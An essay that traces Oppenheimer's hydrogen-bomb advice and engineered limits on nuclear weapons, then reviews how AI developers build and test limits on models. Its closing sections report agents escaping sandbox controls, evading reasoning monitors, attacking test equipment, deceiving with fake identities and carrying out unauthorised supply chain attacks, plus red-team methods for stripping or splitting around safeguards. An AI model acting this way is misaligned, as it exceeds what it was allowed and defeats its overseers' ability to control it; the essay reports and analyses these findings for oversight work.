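The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lawrence and Teller argued that the United States should answer with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than splitting heavy ones.

Oppenheimer set out his worries on 21 October in a letter to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the advisory committee. He wrote that the weapon's design, cost and military value were unknown. He thought it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but he saw danger in treating it as the way to save the country and the peace. He also resented Lawrence for taking the case to senators and military chiefs before the Commission had heard it. Another member, Glenn Seaborg, who was going to be in Sweden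 for the meeting, wrote that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort but could not bring himself to conclude that the country should not make it.

The committee met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and putting more effort into making atomic weapons usable on the battlefield. It estimated that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the Super had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. If one did, the explosion would have no natural upper limit, because engineers could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Such a bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, and nobody could use it only on military targets.

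All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. They disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon unconditionally.

Oppenheimer and Conant were among the six who signed the majority's statement. They believed that "a super bomb should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide and its dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway. But they thought an American programme would not deter it from trying, and if it used the weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the country could set an example of limiting the totality of war by refusing to build the super bomb.

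Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed the minority's statement. They used stronger language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the commitment to depend on other countries. They proposed that the president declare it wrong to start developing the weapon and invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries would very probably detect a test even without inspectors, and that America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if a country broke the pledge.

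The minority's proposal looks the more practical of the two. It could have been tried quickly and abandoned if the Soviet Union refused, and it included a way to detect cheating. But a country could have done years of secret research before it needed a test.

The committee tried to separate technical from political advice but only partly succeeded. Oppenheimer told the hearing that the committee's legal function was technical, so members had put what he called their "editorializing" in annexes. But in the main report they also wrote that they all hoped to avoid the weapon, and they asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. A purely technical answer was probably impossible, because whether to spend heavily on a weapon depends partly on whether one wants it.

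His motives later came under suspicion. *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) concludes from the transcript that neither pacifism nor sympathy for the Soviet Union explained his opposition to a crash programme, and points out that people of very different politics had shared it. They feared, among other things, that such a programme would lead the public and the government to replace political thinking with military thinking.

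The members of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman in a memorandum that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". The memorandum appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. The advisers met again in December, and none wanted to change their advice. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

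Oppenheimer offered to give up his committee's chairmanship that autumn. The Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, refused, so Oppenheimer went on advising what *The Oppenheimer Case* calls "a program in which he had not concurred". His committee discussed only how to make progress and, by his own account, never raised the moral and political questions again.

### The design of 1951

For another year nobody knew how to build a working hydrogen bomb. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to use the radiation from an atomic explosion to compress a separate store of fusion fuel and ignite it. Oppenheimer called the new programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said the only remaining problem was what to do with the weapons. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952, with a force of about ten megatons,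 some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Oppenheimer told the hearing that if the committee had known in 1949 what it learned by 1951, it would have recommended going ahead at full speed. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same testimony, that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". The annexes support the second statement, since their objection was to a weapon of genocide, which a better design would not make more acceptable.

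A plausible explanation is that the poor design of 1949 had made refusal easy. The committee was rejecting something that might never work, in favour of atomic bombs that did. By 1951 refusing meant giving up a weapon that the country could almost certainly have, and that the Soviet Union might discover too. Oppenheimer's own explanation was partly that he had changed his mind about the Soviet Union. He had assumed that it would copy the Americans and might not try if they held back. By 1954 he thought the United States probably could not have stopped it.

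Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, was less critical of the committee than Oppenheimer was of himself. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York judged its overruled advice basically correct. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage bomb until November 1955, which supports his view. The United States could apparently have spent a year seeking Fermi and Rabi's pledge without falling behind. But Truman could not have known that in January 1950, and the Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb sooner than many Americans expected.

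### The loss of his clearance

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance because of 24 allegations, as Physics Today's *Reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* recounts. Many concerned his Communist associations before and during the war. Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, set out the allegations in a letter. He had helped to delay Szilard's petition in 1945.

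The Army had known most of this for ten years. Lansdale testified that his men had opened Oppenheimer's mail and followed him whenever he left Los Alamos, and that security officers had advised against clearing him. Groves thought Oppenheimer was loyal and essential, and said he would clear him "whatever the reports said". The government badly needed a director for its laboratory in 1943, but by 1953 it had a working hydrogen bomb and other physicists willing to advise on the next one.

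The case against Oppenheimer had some basis in fact. He admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain secrets from the project. The government did not punish him for his advice alone, but the critic in *The Oppenheimer Case* estimated that the dispute over hydrogen bomb policy took up about two-thirds of the transcript. Teller testified that he would feel "personally more secure" if others handled public matters.

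The board voted two to one against him. It found no evidence that he was a spy, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but said his position on the hydrogen bomb had made it harder to recruit scientists and had slowed the work. On 29 June 1954 the full Commission upheld the result four to one. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and said his opinions on the bomb had played no part.

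In a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared this treatment might offer advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". At the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, 214 scientists sent the Commission a letter about the case.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, almost 56 years after Oppenheimer's death. She found that the process had been unfair and had broken the Commission's own rules. Her order restored his reputation, but she did not rule on whether he had been right about the hydrogen bomb.

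### What people in AI take from his career

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, used to answer questions about the dangers of his work by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about those dangers, the New York Times reported that he no longer said it. Many people conclude from the remark that makers must settle how to control a technology before it works.

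The sociologist David Collingridge explained why they rarely do. In a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, he wrote that people can still control a technology in its early stages but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a young technology keeps changing and that its effects appear only as people use it on a large scale.

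The atomic bomb fits Collingridge's account fairly well. Few people understood what it would mean in 1942, and by March 1946 the consultants were already worried about an arms race gaining "such momentum that it cannot be stopped". The hydrogen bomb fits less well, because the advisory committee could estimate the area of destruction before anyone had a workable design, and it still lost the argument. More foresight would not have helped, because the bomb's supporters wanted it for its destructive power. Settling control of a technology early gives its makers a better chance of limiting its use, but they also need a sponsor willing to accept limits.

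Frontier AI is closer to the situation Collingridge had in mind, because developers often learn what a general model can do only after training it. For such cases, Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, recommended focusing less on prediction and more on keeping decisions reversible. The 1949 advice was sound by that standard, because the United States could have reversed a decision to hold back, but it could not forget how to make a hydrogen bomb once it had learned.

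Kai Bird, who co-wrote a biography of Oppenheimer, argued in the New York Times in July 2023 that the government's treatment of Oppenheimer had warned generations of scientists against speaking out on public questions, just when people needed to debate technologies such as AI. The record supports the underlying point that a sponsor can withdraw an insider's influence whenever it likes. It doesn't follow that Oppenheimer should have stayed outside. The outsiders' one clear success was the Atomic Energy Act. Szilard, who was one of them, never got his petition to Truman, whereas Oppenheimer's ideas became the basis of American policy at the United Nations.

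AI researchers at private companies are less exposed to government pressure than Oppenheimer was, but in a centralised project they would depend on the state for their jobs and clearances, as he did.

Others think that nothing the scientists did could have mattered much, because of the Soviet Union. David Holloway's view that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did lends this some support. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly about AI, and calls the hope of a safety treaty with China fanciful. Oppenheimer himself had conceded much of this by 1954. But he also told the board that the Soviet Union would have got an atomic bomb much later if the Americans had never built one, because the American success, the publicity and the espionage all made it a higher Soviet priority. And Truman authorised the hydrogen bomb without first asking Moscow for the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had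 proposed. Soviet rivalry made control unlikely, but we can't know that it made control impossible, because one of the two serious proposals was never tried.

Karp, unlike Hinton, concludes that democracies should build AI weapons before their adversaries do. Teller made a similar case to Fermi in October 1945, writing that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He added that international control would rest on a firmer basis once people knew the full extent of the problem.

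The United States built both the atomic bomb and the two-stage hydrogen bomb first, so it never faced a Soviet monopoly, the outcome Karp most wants to avoid with AI. But the lead did not bring the control Teller hoped for. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and the only one with a two-stage hydrogen bomb for another three, but it reached no agreement to limit either weapon in that time. American leaders were free to restrain themselves during those years, but they built more weapons.

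## Were limits built into nuclear weapons and materials themselves?

Engineers built limits into nuclear weapons and materials, but those that lasted mostly protected the American government's control. Coded locks made it harder for allies, thieves and American officers to use a weapon without authority, and low-enriched fuel kept bomb material out of many civilian reactors. Some people hoped early on to make fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) unfit for bombs, but this did not work for plutonium. The civilian commission that held the finished weapons gave them up in stages between 1950 and 1967.

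### Denaturing

The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan hoped that denaturing would make some uranium and plutonium safe enough to distribute freely as reactor fuel. Time magazine wrote that the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing, and that only a few insiders knew how to do it.

Denaturing means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which differs in mass but not in chemical properties. Ordinary chemical processing therefore cannot separate the two. To recover the explosive material, a country would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though a smaller one.

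The public expected too much of denaturing, so Groves called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists to explain it. Twelve people, including Oppenheimer, Compton and Seaborg, signed a statement issued as a press release on 9 April 1946 (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant. They acknowledged that some denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one. They concluded that denaturing would probably be useful within a wider system of control, but that it "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

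At best, then, denaturing would delay bomb-making. The length of the delay depended on whether anyone had secretly built a separation plant, so inspectors would still have to look for one. Outsiders could not judge the claim about denaturing because the technical facts were secret.

Even this modest hope faded for plutonium. In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. Critics have questioned how closely that material resembled what modern power stations discharge, but in 1997 the Department of Energy concluded that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes could be used in a weapon. International inspectors therefore apply the same rules to almost all plutonium.

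### Low-enriched fuel

Denaturing worked better for uranium. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, and enrichment raises that share. Regulators call uranium low-enriched if the share is below 20 per cent. They treat it as unsuitable for direct use in a weapon, but it can still fuel a reactor.

During the 1950s and 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors around the world. Many used highly enriched uranium, which a thief or a government might have diverted to a bomb. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to low-enriched fuel. Engineers had to develop denser fuels, which pack more uranium into the same space, so that converted reactors could do much the same research as before. By the early 2020s the programme and its successors had converted, or confirmed the closure of, more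 than 100 research reactors and medical isotope plants.

Low-enriched fuel is a civilian product with a purpose limit built in. A laboratory cannot turn it into bomb material without an enrichment plant, whatever its director or government intends. The limit is weaker against a country that has such a plant, so it works best with inspections and export controls.

The conversion programme also had legal backing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled in 1986 that American research reactors it licensed must convert once suitable fuel and federal money were available. In 1992 Congress allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors that could not yet use anything else and whose operators had agreed to switch when they could. Congress loosened this rule for some makers of medical isotopes in 2005. Neither measure covered the government's weapons or the Navy's submarines, whose reactors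 run on highly enriched uranium.

### Civilian custody of the weapons

On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium that the Los Alamos scientists had prepared. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top secret study, treats this as the first transfer of custody. The Atomic Energy Act reversed the transfer. From January 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held every bomb, and the armed forces had to ask for them.

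When David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, briefed Truman in April 1947, the United States had about 13 nuclear weapons, none of them assembled. The armed forces nevertheless wanted custody of them. They argued that crews needed to handle the weapons they would use, and that a single chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight. Lilienthal's side replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that scientists needed access to them to find faults and improve the designs.

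In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody of atomic weapons to the military. Truman refused. He said publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities", but privately told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn election. Refusing during a crisis was impressive, but the decision depended on Truman's own judgement because the Act left such transfers to the president.

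| Year | What the armed forces received | What the Commission still held |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts of bombs, for bases in Britain and Guam and for aircraft carriers | All the nuclear cores |
| 1951 | A small number of cores, sent to Guam | The other cores |
| 1953 | Enough cores to match the parts at sites where the United States could decide alone | The other cores |
| 1955 | Some hydrogen bombs | Weapons of more than 600 kilotons, even those on military bases |
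| 1959 | All weapons stationed with the forces, bringing their share to about 82 per cent of the stockpile | A central reserve |
| 1967 | The remaining finished weapons | None |

The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 led the Joint Chiefs of Staff to ask to keep bomb parts abroad, so that in an emergency aircraft would have to fly only the cores across the ocean. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) explains that this greatly improved readiness because the early bombs took so long to arm and load. It also left the Commission with a real check, since a bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion.

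In April 1951 the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for some complete weapons. He called the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the transfer by the time they met. Dean got the impression that Truman would consult the Commission before using the weapons. Another commissioner already considered civilian custody "an empty concept".

The technical case for civilian custody was weakening too. The Commission could no longer defend its claim that soldiers were unable to look after the bombs, because soldiers were doing so every day. At one storage site, called Baker, 11 Commission employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded the weapons and did most of the maintenance. The Commission had no plan for doing this work without the military.

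Early bombs had a removable core, which civilians could keep in a separate building or even on another continent. Later designs sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, so whoever had the weapon also had the material. The stockpile also grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, spread over many bases and ships.

For a time the Commission stationed civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships to watch over the largest weapons. This proved impractical at sea, and in 1956 the Commission began appointing the commanding officers themselves as its custodians. The same officer could then hold a weapon for the Commission and receive it for the military. That year Eisenhower also approved a procedure that let senior commanders declare a defence emergency without asking him first, which would automatically transfer all the Commission's finished weapons to the military. A revised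 agreement in 1960 required the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority to order the transfer. Custody did not itself give the military permission to fire, although Eisenhower had separately authorised some use in advance for air defence.

By 1966 the Commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or 6 per cent of the stockpile, all at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report in 1945, proposed giving them up. The transfer would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer the following February.

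Presidents ended civilian custody of nuclear weapons gradually. They granted one exception after another, each with a plausible military reason, until too little remained to be worth maintaining. Custody had restrained the armed forces for as long as presidents wanted it to, but it never gave the Commission a veto over the president.

### American weapons on allied bases

Once the armed forces had custody, the government worried more about who could physically use a weapon. From 1957 the United States planned to keep nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American detachments would guard them until the president authorised their release. The Pentagon's standard was that nobody should be able to get a weapon without authority except by force.

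Some allied squadrons kept two aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, and commanders wanted weapons already loaded on such aircraft. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected in 1960. Chet Holifield, its acting chairman, accepted that an American sentry beside a parked aircraft might count as custody, but thought custody plainly ended "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson argued that loading the weapon onto an allied aircraft already made custody joint. The State and Defense Departments maintained that the arrangements complied with the law.

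President John F. Kennedy also had doubts about their legality. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. They feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill soldier might try to fire one.

Officials also worried about American units. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a National Security Archive collection, describes a State Department official named Pender who read two papers on the subject and felt that field units would use the weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president. OpEdNews also reports that the Joint Committee wanted to prevent front-line commanders from firing on their own initiative if a stronger conventional force overran them. During the Berlin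 crisis of 1961, Kennedy urged Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to speed up work on the locks. In a letter held by the Archive, he also asked what NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had meant by keeping weapons away from front-line units.

### The directive of June 1962

Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962). Engineers called the locks permissive links, and later permissive action links. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that disabled the weapon until someone entered the right number. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to finish by August 1964.

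Wiesner's covering memorandum lists four possible purposes for a lock, in order of technical difficulty: stopping a disturbed individual, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and making a seized weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power. He thought the available locks would probably stop individuals and would deter troops. They could not fully achieve the last purpose, because captors with enough time might get round the lock, so he wanted research into weapons that would disable themselves if anyone tampered with them.

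Officials could hold the number at any level of command. In an emergency they could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness and the risks of the old arrangement. The lock therefore enforced whatever degree of central control the president wanted at the time.

### The always/never problem

Weapons engineers say that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never work otherwise. They call this the always/never problem, because making one failure less likely can make the other more likely. If a weapon needs a code to unlock it and an enemy attack cuts the communications that carry the code, the lock also stops a legitimate launch. If the crew already has the code, they can fire after losing contact with Washington, but they can also fire without orders. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its history that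 the need for quick reaction was not "by any means compatible" with protection against inadvertent launch.

Commanders generally cared more about "always", since their job was to be ready for a surprise attack. Some worried that hastily fitted locks would make the weapons unreliable. Wiesner replied that the devices were too simple to cause that problem, but he admitted that a weapon would be useless if the number needed to unlock it never arrived. The NATO locks received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), but the Navy's ballistic missile submarines had no comparable external codes until the 1990s and instead required several crew members to act together.

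### Did the Minuteman code consist of eight zeros?

The best-known story about commanders' resistance concerns Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based missile. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch control officer from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, and later founded Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the secret unlock code to 00000000. IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes* repeats his explanation that the command cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorised launches.

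Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military had told Congress nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied with extracts from Air Force manuals. The 1973 edition required crews to keep the eight switches on the unlocking panel at zero under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else, so a crew member only had to turn another switch. By March 1978, the checklist included a step for entering an unlock code.

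The two sides may partly disagree about whether a row of zeros that nobody changed counts as a code. Blair's stronger evidence is an official Strategic Air Command history for 1977, which says the command needed to remove the unlock code from the launch centres and send it with a launch order instead. So crews already had the code before the change, whatever it was. The command made the change to save money by using fewer crews and to let one officer sleep during a shift.

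The evidence for the story is much weaker for 1962, its usual starting date, than for the early 1970s. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put permissive links on Minuteman at all, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes from outside, as F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* describes.

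### Whom the limits bound

A permissive action link restricts everyone below the president but leaves the president free to attack any target for any reason. It makes his control more secure, so Kennedy had reason to want it for his own weapons. American presidents never installed a device that would check whether a war was lawful or whether Congress had approved it.

Limits on the government itself were laws or treaties. No hardware enforced the British veto in the Quebec Agreement, and American officials persuaded Britain to give it up in January 1948, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was more demanding because it required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

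The contrast between locks that serve a sponsor and laws that bind it is useful, but several of the cases don't fit it neatly. People within a government want different things, and a lock that served Kennedy was a burden to some of his generals. The NATO locks also answered a complaint from Congress that the executive branch was letting American weapons leave the country's custody. In that respect, they helped Congress hold the executive to the law. Low-enriched fuel did physically constrain the American government in some of its own research reactors, but the government gave up little because it kept plenty of highly enriched uranium for weapons and submarines.

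The clearest exception is the Thor missile, which the United States supplied to Britain in the late 1950s. Launching one required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American, so neither government could fire it alone. The Pentagon acknowledged that the two countries jointly controlled the missile but insisted that the Americans kept custody of the warhead. The United States accepted a physical veto because Thor could not reach the Soviet Union from America and so needed British territory. The United States also had bombers that could attack without a British key, and by the time Thor was retired in 1963, it had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil.

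## How are limits built into AI systems, and do they hold?

Developers limit AI models by training them to refuse some requests, leaving dangerous material out of their training data, and adding filters and access rules. In tests from 2025 and 2026, these limits mostly worked well against customers who used a model through its developer's servers. They are much weaker against anyone who can retrain the model. Some rules are also harder to build in than others, and a ban on mass domestic surveillance is one of the hardest.

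### Training a model to refuse

During fine-tuning, developers train a model to refuse certain requests. They first write a document describing how they want it to behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. People or other models then grade sample answers against the document, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those graded highly. Once the model is in use, the document affects its answers mainly through the tendencies this training left in its weights.

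OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its flagship model, describes using a large and varied set of examples so that the model's judgement will carry over to new situations. The main attraction of refusal training is that developers can restrict anything that shows in a request, including its apparent purpose, without having to foresee every case. But it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to any particular request.

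Anthropic has published figures on how often such training works. In September 2026 it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the company sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without added instructions, the model gave a harmless answer 94.67 per cent of the time. On Anthropic's website, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation, the figure was 99.53 per cent. Failures fell from about one request in 19 to about one in 210. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

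The model did worse in longer conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat readier than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check.

Anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training with a little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards permanent and found that attackers could consistently remove them within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Refusal training leaves the model's underlying abilities intact because fine-tuning usually changes its behaviour only superficially. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, without safeguards, in testing.

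The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured some of those underlying abilities in late 2026. With its safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake made the task easier than AISI intended. Even so, the result suggests how much a customer might gain if the safeguards failed.

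### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering tries to keep a model from ever acquiring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that might help someone build a weapon.

First, the researchers used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4 per cent of the main collection. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents. The milder version put back those from the final stage of training that a classifier rated harmless. The classifier took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

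The researchers tested the models on related but harmless biology, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the hardest format, which didn't show the models the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. They had about as much general knowledge as an unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the kind of material they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance, withstanding over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after initial training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which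 did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

This is good evidence that a limit can survive for a while when someone else has the weights. But the attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training (305 million ÷ 550 billion tokens). A government that wanted the knowledge back could train for far longer, and its own laboratories might have better material to train on.

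Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often improved their scores on the test.

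Filtering can therefore restrict what a model knows if developers can separate the documents containing dangerous knowledge from the rest. It works better for biological weapons than for hacking, because models learn to break software and to repair it from much of the same text. Filtering is also hard for outsiders to check. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

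### Classifiers around the model

A classifier can block an exchange that the model's own training would have allowed. Anthropic screens Fable 5.1 for hacking in two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and whether an exchange is blocked depends on both results. When one is blocked, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services.

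With all safeguards off, the new model wrote a working attack on part of an outdated version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the model gives customers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does when the classifiers are on.

Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get round these safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by giving Fable 5.1 harmless-looking pieces of the work and having a weaker model supply the critical parts. Anthropic thought that weaker models could probably have done this unaided. But the method points to a general problem with classifiers. They judge the work they see, but the harm may come from how someone combines it with other work.

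Classifiers also need something to detect, and the form of a program can serve as a rough substitute for the user's intentions. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code, which a program's defenders usually have, but Anthropic blocks it from doing so in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Some honest researchers also work on compiled programs, and Anthropic accepts that it will block some legitimate work.

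Removing a classifier is easy for whoever runs the servers, since it is separate software and switching it off leaves the model unchanged.

### One model with two sets of limits

Because classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can apply different ones to different customers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to selected testers. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

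Tiered access restricts who may use a capability, but the developer can change a customer's tier at any time, and can also change what all customers may use. In June 2026 Anthropic released the first public Mythos-class model, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had built new safeguards in the meantime, but it decided for itself that they were sufficient.

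O'Brien and colleagues suggest a sturdier form of tiered access. A developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and let only trusted users connect the two. Someone who stole the model's weights would still lack that knowledge.

Both versions assume that the most trusted customers need the fewest limits. That makes sense for a hospital laboratory or a security company, but it does little to restrain a government, which would normally be among the most trusted customers.

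### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

Classifiers and tiers work only while the model runs somewhere the developer controls. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra and restricted who could open them. It also began monitoring all of the model's work with software that alerts staff who can stop a task.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise the alarm, and OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

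Much of this monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that models of Astra's class could sometimes evade such monitoring when testers told them to try. It had not found them doing so in ordinary use.

A developer that controls the servers can also look for patterns across many requests, which it can't do once a customer has its own copy of the model.

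### Staying within the assigned task

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps without a person approving each one, so a use limit has to hold throughout the task. Developers say an agent stays within scope when it does only what its operator has authorised. GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests, but much worse in a test by AISI.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
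|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way to do a task after a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the test equipment when a hacking problem was very hard | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completed an attack on software outside the test's scope | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

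OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards that customers encounter, to see how the model itself behaved. It built the third test after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in such a test did not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

For the result it published on 28 September, AISI gave the models a security task in a simulated environment and did not authorise attacks on outside software. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra still completed a supply chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software that the target depends on. GPT-5.5, an older model that AISI tested less often, never did. Astra also deceived the simulated developers with fake identities it had created, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

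One possible explanation is that AISI's instructions were unclear. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in an earlier AISI exercise after testers gave it live internet access without explaining exactly how to use it. In the Astra study, however, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes classed an action as out of scope in its written reasoning and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

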